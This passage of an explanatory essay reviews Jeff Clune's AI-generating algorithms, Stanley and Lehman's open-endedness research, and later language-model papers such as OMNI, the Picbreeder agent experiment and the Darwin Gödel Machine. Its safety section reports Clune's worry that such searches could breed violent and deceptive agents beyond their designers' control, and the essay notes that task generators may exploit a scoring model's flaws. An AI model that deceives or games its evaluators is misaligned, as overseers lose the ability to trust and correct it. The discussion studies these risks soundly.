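Similarly, Clune reports that artificial handwritten digits looked alien, yet learners trained on them could recognize real ones. By the end of 2019, learners trained nine times faster on artificial data than on real data. They also did better when the generator used 32 fixed batches in a learned order than when it kept producing new examples at random.

Such and colleagues then used the method to speed up architecture search. Testing candidate networks on artificial data cut the training time per test by a factor of 300, and the search found better networks than comparable methods did. So the practical benefit was for the architecture pillar. Apart from one small test in which an agent balanced a pole, the experiments dealt with labelled images, which is very different from generating worlds.

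Clune's larger hope was that a neural network could generate any learning environment, a property he calls "Darwin Complete". POET falls well short of this because it could never generate a door or a game of chess. But Clune warned that if a generator could produce anything, there might be too many possibilities to search.

### The open-ended approach

Clune does not expect the target-task approach to produce general AI, and he supports this view with Stanley and Lehman's example of trying to breed intelligence from bacteria by giving them IQ tests. Every bacterium would fail, so the scores would give no guidance until evolution had already produced something about as clever as a child. Any measure that gave a signal earlier would probably be deceptive.

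He prefers an algorithm that keeps inventing environments and solving them, in the expectation that general AI will eventually turn up as a solution to some of them. The difficulty is deciding which environments to reward. Clune admits that he has no answer, but suggests two conditions. Agents from earlier environments should, after some learning, do well in the new one faster than agents that start from scratch. They should also still have something to learn there. An invented example shows how this would work for agents that can already find their way through a maze:

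| New environment | Training from scratch | Training after transfer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same maze in another colour | 1,000 steps | 0 steps | Nothing left to learn |
| A list of arbitrary symbols to memorize | 1,000 steps | 1,000 steps | Earlier skills don't help |
| A maze with locked doors | 5,000 steps | 2,000 steps | Meets both conditions |
| A maze with no way out | Never solved | Never solved | Too hard |

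The transfer condition is meant to exclude tasks that are difficult in arbitrary ways, and the learning condition excludes tasks that are too easy or too hard, as POET's score limits do. Some very dull tasks still meet both conditions. Clune's lecture slides from some years later, *Open-ended Agent Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, give the example of learning pi to more and more decimal places. An agent can always learn more digits, but they are never new in an interesting way. The task seems to pass the transfer condition too, because an agent that knows 17 digits will reach 40 sooner than a beginner.

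### Can you aim at general AI without making it the objective?

Clune thanks Stanley and Lehman first in his acknowledgements, and their influence on him is easy to see. Yet his goal of building general AI seems to contradict their argument that aiming at something so ambitious is likely to fail.

Clune agrees with Stanley and Lehman about how the algorithm should work. On the podcast TalkRL in March 2023, he said that human-level AI can't be the objective of an open-ended AI-GA. The researcher can hope for it, but the search must not score agents on it. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) had already distinguished the "ideal objective", which is what the experimenter wants, from the "explicit incentives", which are what the search rewards. If we imagine evolution as an attempt to create intelligence, intelligence was the ideal objective, while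 the explicit incentives were to survive and reproduce.

This resolves the contradiction for the algorithm itself, because a search that doesn't use a measure of intelligence can't be misled by one. Such a search can still go wrong in other ways, for example by filling up with dull tasks. An AI-GA that trained its agents to pass a particular test of intelligence could be misled by that test.

The answer is less convincing for the people who run the algorithm, because somebody has to decide which runs to continue. Clune told TalkRL that researchers should look at what the agents are doing and use their judgement. If the agents were electing leaders, inventing technologies or teaching one another, he would take that as a sign of progress. That seems sensible late in a run, but suppose a laboratory tries a hundred versions of an AI-GA for a week each and keeps the one whose agents look cleverest.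 It is then selecting for intelligence and may discard the version that would have gone furthest, much as selecting by the IQ test would eliminate every bacterium.

Choosing what to research raises the same problem. Stanley and Lehman meant their argument against objectives to apply to scientists as well as algorithms, and Clune recommends AI-GAs to scientists partly because they may be the fastest path to general AI. He also specifies some of the stepping stones in advance through his pillars, although he offers his ideas about environments only as a starting point and expects that nobody has had the best ideas yet.

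Clune also thinks AI-GAs would be worth building even if the manual path had already succeeded, because they could show how intelligence arises and what other forms it might take. Studying them out of that curiosity is roughly what Stanley and Lehman recommend, but a researcher who would drop them as soon as another method looked closer to general AI is still pursuing general AI as an objective.

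### Which is the larger project?

Stanley does not seem to have published his own assessment of AI-GAs. He and his co-authors suggested in the paper on Generative Teaching Networks that such networks might one day be a key to creating AI-GAs, but a single sentence in a joint paper is weak evidence of his own view. A comparison of his aims with Clune's therefore has to rest on texts they wrote separately. The main one on Stanley's side is the 2017 essay on open-endedness, which he wrote with Lehman and Lisa Soros.

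In it, Stanley and colleagues present open-endedness as a grand challenge in its own right. They think it could be a path to AI, perhaps the only one, since open-ended evolution produced human minds. But evolution produced much besides minds, and they also want algorithms that endlessly invent buildings, medicines, music and game worlds. They imagine a system that could help lawmakers find loopholes in a bill before anyone exploits them.

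They also see open-endedness as part of intelligence. Defining intelligence as efficient problem-solving leaves out how people make up new problems and create things for fun. On this view, an AI that solved every problem it was given but never came up with its own would still lack something important.

Clune treats AI-GAs and open-ended algorithms as separate but closely related challenges. An AI-GA could aim at passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, and stop when it succeeded. An open-ended algorithm could produce new music forever without producing general AI. Both sides agree that the two goals are distinct, but they differ in which they put first. For Stanley, Lehman and Soros, AI is one possible product of open-endedness. Clune shares their fascination with open-endedness, but in Gormely's (2022) profile for the Vector Institute, *New Vector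 Faculty Member Jeff Clune’s quest to create open-ended AI systems*, he said that AI-GAs also interest him as perhaps the fastest path to human-like general intelligence.

This difference could matter in practice, because an algorithm that invented nothing but wonderful music for years would be a triumph by the standards of the 2017 essay but would do little to advance general AI. Lehman's position is harder to place, since he co-wrote the essay with Stanley and the safety paper with Clune.

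### A fourth pillar: human data

In 2019 Clune described an AI-GA as starting from scratch, though he suggested that access to the internet could speed it up. After the success of large language models, he turned this suggestion into a fourth pillar, which is to train on large amounts of human data before the rest of the process begins.

His own example was VPT (Video PreTraining), a project he worked on at OpenAI. The team wanted an agent that could make a diamond pickaxe in the video game Minecraft, which takes a person more than 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions. An agent that starts with random actions has almost no chance of earning the reward. Online videos show people playing, but not which keys they press. So the team paid people to play, recorded their actions, and used the recordings to train a network to infer actions from video. This network labelled about 70,000 hours of online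 footage, and a second network learned to play by imitating the people in that footage. After further training with reinforcement learning, the agent could make the pickaxe.

Clune told TalkRL that human data was optional but might bring AI-GAs decades closer. In the abstract of a talk from around the same time, *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning via Quality Diversity, Open-Ended and AI-Generating Algorithms*, he went further and called pre-training on human data a likely essential ingredient. He still didn't think it would be enough. A model trained only on human data is unlikely to know a cure for cancer, because no human knows one. To find one, it would have to run experiments and learn from the results, which still requires generating new problems and data.

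Calling the change a "fourth pillar" understates it. Language models acquired much of their ability from human writing, using architectures and training methods that people had designed. That was a success for learning from data, but not for algorithms that invent their own environments. The reliance on human writing also weakens the analogy with evolution, which did not start from the work of an earlier civilization.

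### Views on safety

Clune states that AI-GAs are more dangerous than the manual path. They are meant to start a runaway process that ends in something smarter than people, and adding the last missing ingredient might produce a sudden, unexpected jump. Their creators would have less control over the resulting AI's values. An AI-GA that copied the competition in nature might produce violent and deceptive agents because those traits helped them win, and somebody might use this method anyway if it were the fastest. The resulting AI would probably also be harder to understand than one that people had built piece by piece, although he notes that ordinary neural networks are already very hard to understand. He also worries that the process could create suffering in simulated agents, as evolution did in animals.

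Clune published the idea anyway, after long discussions with people who thought he shouldn't. He believes technology does more good than harm, though he says this could be an exception. He also finds it hard to imagine society leaving the fastest path to general AI unexplored, and thinks people can prepare better if they know about it.

These are decent reasons to publish a warning, but weaker reasons to urge researchers to join and society to invest much more, as Clune also does. If AI-GAs are coming anyway, extra researchers mainly make them arrive sooner, unless enough of those researchers work on safety. Clune does call for safety research specific to AI-GAs and wants the people building them to take part.

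Stanley and colleagues had been more hopeful in 2017, in a short passage on how to give an AI human values. They suggested that it may be easier to work out which environments encourage such values than to define the values mathematically, for example by creating an artificial world in which "gentle cooperation naturally flourishes". Clune's violent agents and these gentle ones would come from the same mechanism under different conditions. The passage is too brief and speculative to count as Stanley's settled view of AI risk, and it doesn't explain how anyone would know whether the cooperation was sincere or would last outside the artificial world.

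The main question in the 2020 paper is whether anyone can choose those conditions reliably. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a tension between creativity and control. Safety researchers usually want an AI to pursue exactly what its designers intended, while an open-ended search is useful because it produces things its designers didn't foresee. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that evolution selected humans for reproduction, but we no longer simply pursue it. People use birth control and care about justice and art, and much of what we value comes from this departure. An AI that departed from its training as far as we have from evolution's incentives might also end up with admirable values, but its designers would have had no say in them.

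They cite historical examples of both success and failure. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. Cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage and had no effect on the pest. The foxes show that people can reshape what an open-ended process has produced, but the breeders were much smarter than the foxes.

The paper makes few firm recommendations and instead proposes experiments. Researchers could run a search for a while, copy it, and let the copies continue separately to see how far their results diverge. They could also try to make MAP-Elites fill certain cells of its grid without ever finding a good solution for a forbidden cell. The second test would be especially informative because goal switching makes it hard to control which cells the search fills.

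Clune has continued to speak about the risks of AI. In the TalkRL interview he put the chance of general AI by 2030 at 30%, defining it as AI able to do half of the work people were paid for in 2023. He said society needed to think hard about whether to build it and how fast, and he wanted everyone in the field to take something like a doctor's oath to do no harm. In 2024 he co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. The article, published in *Science*, called for more safety research and stronger government oversight.

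Lehman's later writing deals more with how AI affects its users. In *Machine Love* (2023), he argued that machine-learning systems often optimize for what users want in the moment, because it is easy to measure, and neglect what helps them flourish. This resembles his and Stanley's earlier criticism of objectives, but here the misleading score affects people's lives rather than a robot in a maze.

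## Papers with language models and the move to separate companies (2020–2026)

Clune led a research team at OpenAI from 2020 to 2022. Stanley led a different team there, the Open-Endedness team, according to Lila Sciences' *Kenneth Stanley, PhD*. Lehman also worked at OpenAI and published with Stanley. In Lila Sciences' *What’s a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026), he recalls that Uber and OpenAI both treated open-endedness as "an interesting side quest".

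By 2023 all three had left, and Stanley had co-founded Maven, a social network meant to encourage chance encounters instead of rewarding popularity. The three kept writing papers together, most of which used language models for jobs that had previously needed a person or a hand-written formula.

### Evolution through Large Models

The first such job was mutation. Researchers have long tried to evolve computer programs, but a random change to a program usually breaks it. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022, with Stanley as senior author) used a language model to make the changes instead. The model had learned from programmers' edits to real code and the short notes they wrote about each edit. Given a program and a note such as "Small change to make_walker function", it produced a plausible edit.

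In a small test, the team put up to five bugs into a short program and checked whether a single mutation could repair it. The language model could repair five bugs this way, but random mutation never did in 100,000 attempts, because it had to get every change right at once.

In the main experiment, they used the model inside MAP-Elites, a search algorithm that keeps the best candidate in each cell of a grid. The candidates were Python programs describing two-dimensional robots made of weights and springs. The grid had 12 divisions each for height, width and mass, or 1,728 cells, and the best robot in a cell was the one that travelled furthest. Each run began with one simple hand-written robot and tried about a million edits. With nearly every starting robot, the search filled most or all of the grid, although the language model had not been trained on programs of this kind. Retraining the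 model on the edits that MAP-Elites had accepted improved the search a lot.

Lehman and colleagues then trained another language model on up to 280,000 of these programs and used reinforcement learning to teach it to design a robot for a given terrain. It learned to produce a different robot for each terrain, such as a short robot for a tunnel. But training sometimes failed. The model also handled only three terrains at a time, so it may have learned three good designs without gaining much general ability to invent.

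The larger aim was to get past POET's main limit, its narrow range of environments. If agents could leave inventions in a shared world, each invention might make others possible, as doors led to keys and keys to lock picks. The experiment produced inventions but had no shared world to put them in. People had also chosen in advance which differences to explore, namely height, width and mass.

### Filtering out dull tasks

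An algorithm that keeps generating tasks has to choose which ones to train an agent on. A common method is to measure learning progress, meaning how fast the agent's success rate on a task is changing. This excludes tasks that are too easy or too hard, but leaves many dull ones. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware in slightly new ways. Each arrangement is new and learnable, so a measure of learning progress never excludes it.

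They had no formula for what makes a task interesting, and they expected any formula to go wrong once an algorithm optimized for it. People write a great deal about what interests and bores them, however, and language models learn from that writing. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a language model as a "model of interestingness":

1. The algorithm measures the agent's learning progress on each task and gives tasks with more progress a higher chance of selection.
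2. The language model receives a list of tasks that the agent already does well and predicts which others people would find interesting to learn next.
3. The algorithm multiplies the chance of every boring task by 0.001 and rescales the chances so that they add up to 1.

Suppose an agent that can already collect wood is making equal progress on "collect three wood" and "make a stone pickaxe". If the algorithm used only learning progress, it would select each task half the time. If the language model labels the first task boring, that task's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.0005, and the algorithm selects it about once in a thousand selections.

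Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter (a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft), a grid world called BabyAI, and a realistic simulated kitchen. In Crafter, they hid 15 interesting tasks among 90 boring ones and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. The kitchen had no fixed list of tasks, so GPT-4 proposed new ones and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had completed them. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs.

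| Test | Random choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

A task counted as learned at a success rate of 20% in the first two environments and 60% in the kitchen. In Crafter, OMNI's agents even learned more of the boring tasks, although they rarely trained on them, because other tasks involve the same steps. Making a pickaxe, for example, requires collecting plenty of wood.

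These results show that filtering helps, but the boring tasks in Crafter were easy to identify. They were mostly repeats with a different number, such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood. In further tests, they were combinations of other tasks or the same task in different words. In the kitchen, the two comparison methods drew their tasks at random, and most of those were too difficult. GPT-4's advantage there may have come largely from proposing tasks the agent could learn, whether or not they were interesting.

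Clune and other colleagues extended the method in *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), in which a language model writes the code for entire new environments. The model uses a few related tasks from the archive to invent each new one. A check then compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive. This helps because the model can't process the whole archive at once, and because judging an idea is often easier than coming up with a good one.

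All three contributed to *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), which applied the same approach to opinion pieces, short stories and poems. A language model generated the variations and evaluated both their quality and their differences, for example in tone. There is no good formula for the tone of a poem, so using a model to evaluate the writing made quality diversity possible in fields where it had been impractical. Human readers largely agreed with the model's evaluations.

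### Can a model trained on human writing recognize something new?

Such a model may favor what people already like and miss important stepping stones that look dull or wrong. Zhang and colleagues warned of a similar problem, that a task generator trained to produce tasks the model rates highly would probably find the model's flaws. They suggested correcting the model with regular human feedback.

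Recognizing a discovery often takes familiar knowledge, so the worry is easy to overstate. Stanley could see a car in a mutated alien face because he knew what cars look like, and a model trained on human data contains that information too. It is much harder to see the value of something before anyone knows what it will lead to, and the OMNI experiments didn't test whether a model can do that.

A recent experiment comes closer. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Picbreeder for *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* and replaced its visitors with AI agents that could see the images. In each session, an agent with no assigned target picked an image from a shared archive, bred it for 20 generations, then published the result for other agents to use. Each run had 2,000 sessions. The table shows how varied the resulting archives were, with higher numbers meaning more variety.

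| Who chose the images | Variety in appearance | Variety in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choice) | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| AI agents | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| AI agents with 1,000 assigned personalities | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| People | 0.681 | 0.730 |

The ordinary agents made more recognizable images than random choice did, but their archives were hardly more varied. The agents kept returning to favourites and published dozens of near-copies of the same fox or fishbone. People took larger steps between images. One human line of descent went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car, while the agents' car came from a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament.

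Giving the agents different personalities seemed to close the gap in meaning, but 10–20% of those archives consisted of noisy patterns that meant nothing to a human viewer. The measure relied on captions written by the same AI model that controlled the agents, and that model evidently wrote detailed captions even for noise. A personality could also make an agent more likely to persist with one idea. One agent looking for the colour of terracotta published a large set of nearly identical reddish squares.

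This suggests that the agents could recognize a good image but were bad at leaving it for a stranger one. Earle and colleagues mainly used one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so other models might do better. Newer models won't necessarily improve on it, since Gemini 3 Pro did worse in their tests and fixated even more on perfecting particular images.

### The same skull in two networks

The three researchers' most recent joint argument is also based on Picbreeder. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley ask whether a neural network that performs well must also represent its subject well internally. They compare two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Picbreeder's users bred the first one in 74 generations, according to *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012).

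A Picbreeder network takes the position of a point and returns its colour, so running it on every point draws one complete image. Each neuron inside the network also has a value at every point, and drawing those values shows what the neuron contributes. Kumar and colleagues made their comparison as follows:

1. They rearranged the original skull network into regular layers without changing what it computed. This was necessary because conventional training failed on the network's original structure.
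2. They took a network with the same layers, gave it random weights and trained it to match the skull's colour at every point. The training used gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the error.
3. When the two pictures looked identical, they drew the values of every neuron in both networks.
4. They varied one weight at a time and watched how each picture changed.

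In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and different neurons corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. Changing one weight might open the mouth wider or make the skull wink. The trained network was a patchwork, and symmetry appeared only at the final output. Changing any one of its weights distorted the skull in a meaningless way and usually ruined the symmetry.

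Two networks can draw the same picture but respond differently when a weight changes. Let x be the horizontal distance from the middle of a picture, negative on the left and positive on the right. One network computes the brightness as a·|x|, while another computes it as a·x on the right and −b·x on the left. If the weights a and b are both 2, the networks draw the same picture. If a changes to 3, the first picture stays symmetrical but the second doesn't.

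Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of arrangement "fractured", because the network stores one idea in several unconnected pieces. They call a network "entangled" when a change to one feature also disturbs others that should be independent. They hypothesize that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce both faults, and that these make it harder for a network to generalize, create and keep learning.

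They explain this by the order in which features were discovered. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like a skull, and a face with eyes and a mouth also appeared before the skull did. Later images inherited these features. Gradient descent fitted the network directly to the finished picture, so nothing required the network to learn symmetry first. On this account, stepping stones matter even when a direct route reaches the same result, because they produce a network that is easier to build on.

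Kumar and colleagues also changed many weights together in random directions, to test whether the trained network was orderly in some way that single neurons and weights don't reveal. The trained network's skull still became badly distorted, while the Picbreeder skull varied sensibly. They found similar results with two other Picbreeder images.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The Picbreeder network also started very small, changed by mutation, and was bred by people who like symmetry and tend to choose images with attractive offspring. Woolley and Stanley's earlier experiments are some evidence that the fixed target matters. When they used Picbreeder's own algorithm to evolve networks towards finished images, the results were larger than the original networks, even when they matched the picture. That makes gradient descent less likely to be the whole explanation, but it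 doesn't rule out the influence of human taste.

An earlier study shows that orderly networks are common on Picbreeder but not guaranteed. In *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System*, Huizinga, Stanley and Clune (2017) labelled what each connection did in 13 networks, 12 of which produced the images users had bred from most often. All 13 had some connections with a sensible effect. In a picture of an object under a spotlight, one connection changed only the object's shadow, while another resized the object and the shadow together. But in an image called "Dolphin", most connections changed the eye, snout, head and water at once.

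The labels were partly subjective, although online workers who didn't know the hypothesis gave similar labels for the spotlight image. Across 9,585 networks, Huizinga and colleagues also found that more modular networks had more descendants, but the correlation was only 0.026, which accounts for less than 0.1 per cent of the variation.

### From skulls to language models

Kumar and colleagues use the picture of the skull as an analogy for a large AI model. The picture shows the network's output for every possible input, so it corresponds to everything a language model could write. All of that writing might look right even though the model is disorganized inside.

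They support the analogy with odd failures. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests it had no single procedure for adding. GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. They also cite studies of models' internal workings, one of which found that a model trained on the board game Othello had learned many narrow rules instead of the general ones.

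The Othello study is better evidence than the failures, because a model with one general procedure could still fail on unusual inputs. The failures also come from a few trials on old models, and GPT-4 no longer made GPT-3's mistake. Kumar and colleagues reply that more training may hide the fracture without repairing it, as it did with the skull. This is possible, but then better answers can't count against the hypothesis, and only examining the models' internals could settle it.

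The two cases also differ greatly. The trained network had to draw only one skull, so it gained nothing by learning that skulls are symmetrical. A language model learns from a huge number of examples, and reusing one rule for many of them may be the easiest way to fit them. Kumar and colleagues accept that this might unify the pieces and propose training a network on many skulls to find out. They expect fracture to persist at the frontiers of knowledge, where examples are scarce. Even so, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has used language models to discover more efficient ways to do certain calculations, so fracture evidently doesn't prevent all original work.

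The 2026 Picbreeder experiment gives a little support to the idea that the route to an image matters, and that human judgement adds something too. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, a summary by Sakana AI, where some of the researchers work, states that a skull bred by AI agents changed more smoothly than one trained by gradient descent, but less cleanly than the human-bred skull. However, the evidence again comes from one kind of image, and the experiment isn't wholly independent, because Akarsh Kumar worked on both papers.

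### Clune's self-improving agents

With other colleagues, Clune was meanwhile applying open-ended search to AI research itself. He was a senior author of *The AI Scientist* (2024), about a system meant to carry out a whole research project, from the idea to the written paper. The *Darwin Gödel Machine*, by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu, Clune and others, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, has AI agents rewrite their own code. An agent here is a language model plus the program that gives it instructions and tools, and only the program changes:

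1. The archive starts with one simple coding agent.
2. The algorithm picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
3. That agent edits a copy of its own program.
4. The new agent takes a coding test. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. *Hyperagents* (2026), also by Zhang, Clune and others, lets agents rewrite even the procedure that produces the changes.

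This departs clearly from novelty search, because scores help decide which agents reproduce. It is closer to Go-Explore, which also combined a target score with an archive. The archive gives some protection against deception, because a weak agent can still become the ancestor of a strong one.

Whether it gives enough depends on the goal. Stanley and Lehman never objected to using objectives for modest improvements, and a better score on a coding test may be one. But the system is supposed to get better at improving itself, which the test measures only indirectly. An agent might score well by becoming very good at routine repairs, while a lower-scoring agent has a change that would make its descendants much better. The algorithm keeps both but gives the first more chances to reproduce.

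### Lila Sciences and Recursive

Stanley and Lehman now work at Lila Sciences, a company that combines AI with automated laboratories. Stanley began building its open-endedness team in 2025, and Lehman was one of his first hires. The team had nine people by September 2026. Its projects include searches for new mRNA medicines and for quantum dots, tiny crystals used in electronics.

In a company profile, Lila Sciences describes open-endedness as central to its work but names no discovery by the team so far. According to the profile, the team planned to release a set of papers in autumn 2026, along with a white paper on generating ideas, judging how interesting they are, examining how models represent them, and automating the whole research cycle. The second topic continues OMNI, and the third continues the work on fractured representations.

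Clune co-founded Recursive, also known as Recursive Superintelligence, in January 2026. The company plans to build AI that improves AI through open-ended algorithms, then to apply the method to other sciences. According to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the company raised that amount at a valuation of $4.65 billion and had not published any technical results at its launch. The investment shows that some investors find the plan plausible, but it is not evidence that the plan works.

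In the profile of Stanley's team, Clune calls Recursive the closest analogue to Lila that he knows of, except that it applies open-endedness to self-improving AI instead of the physical sciences. That makes Recursive's results harder to check. Lila can make a proposed material and measure it, while Recursive has to judge whether a new version of an AI is better at improving AI. Mistakes could also accumulate, because later agents would build on stepping stones that don't work.

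Both companies also need AI that has good new ideas. Thomas Sheppard, a researcher on Stanley's team, told Lila Sciences that current systems show some incremental creativity but that transformative creativity probably needs another breakthrough. Lehman is more hopeful, and points out that evolution, "a simple brainless algorithm", produced people. The Picbreeder agents, which kept returning to their favourites, fit Sheppard's view better. Clune is betting that open-ended algorithms can make up for this weakness, but the gains on coding tests are too narrow to show that they can.
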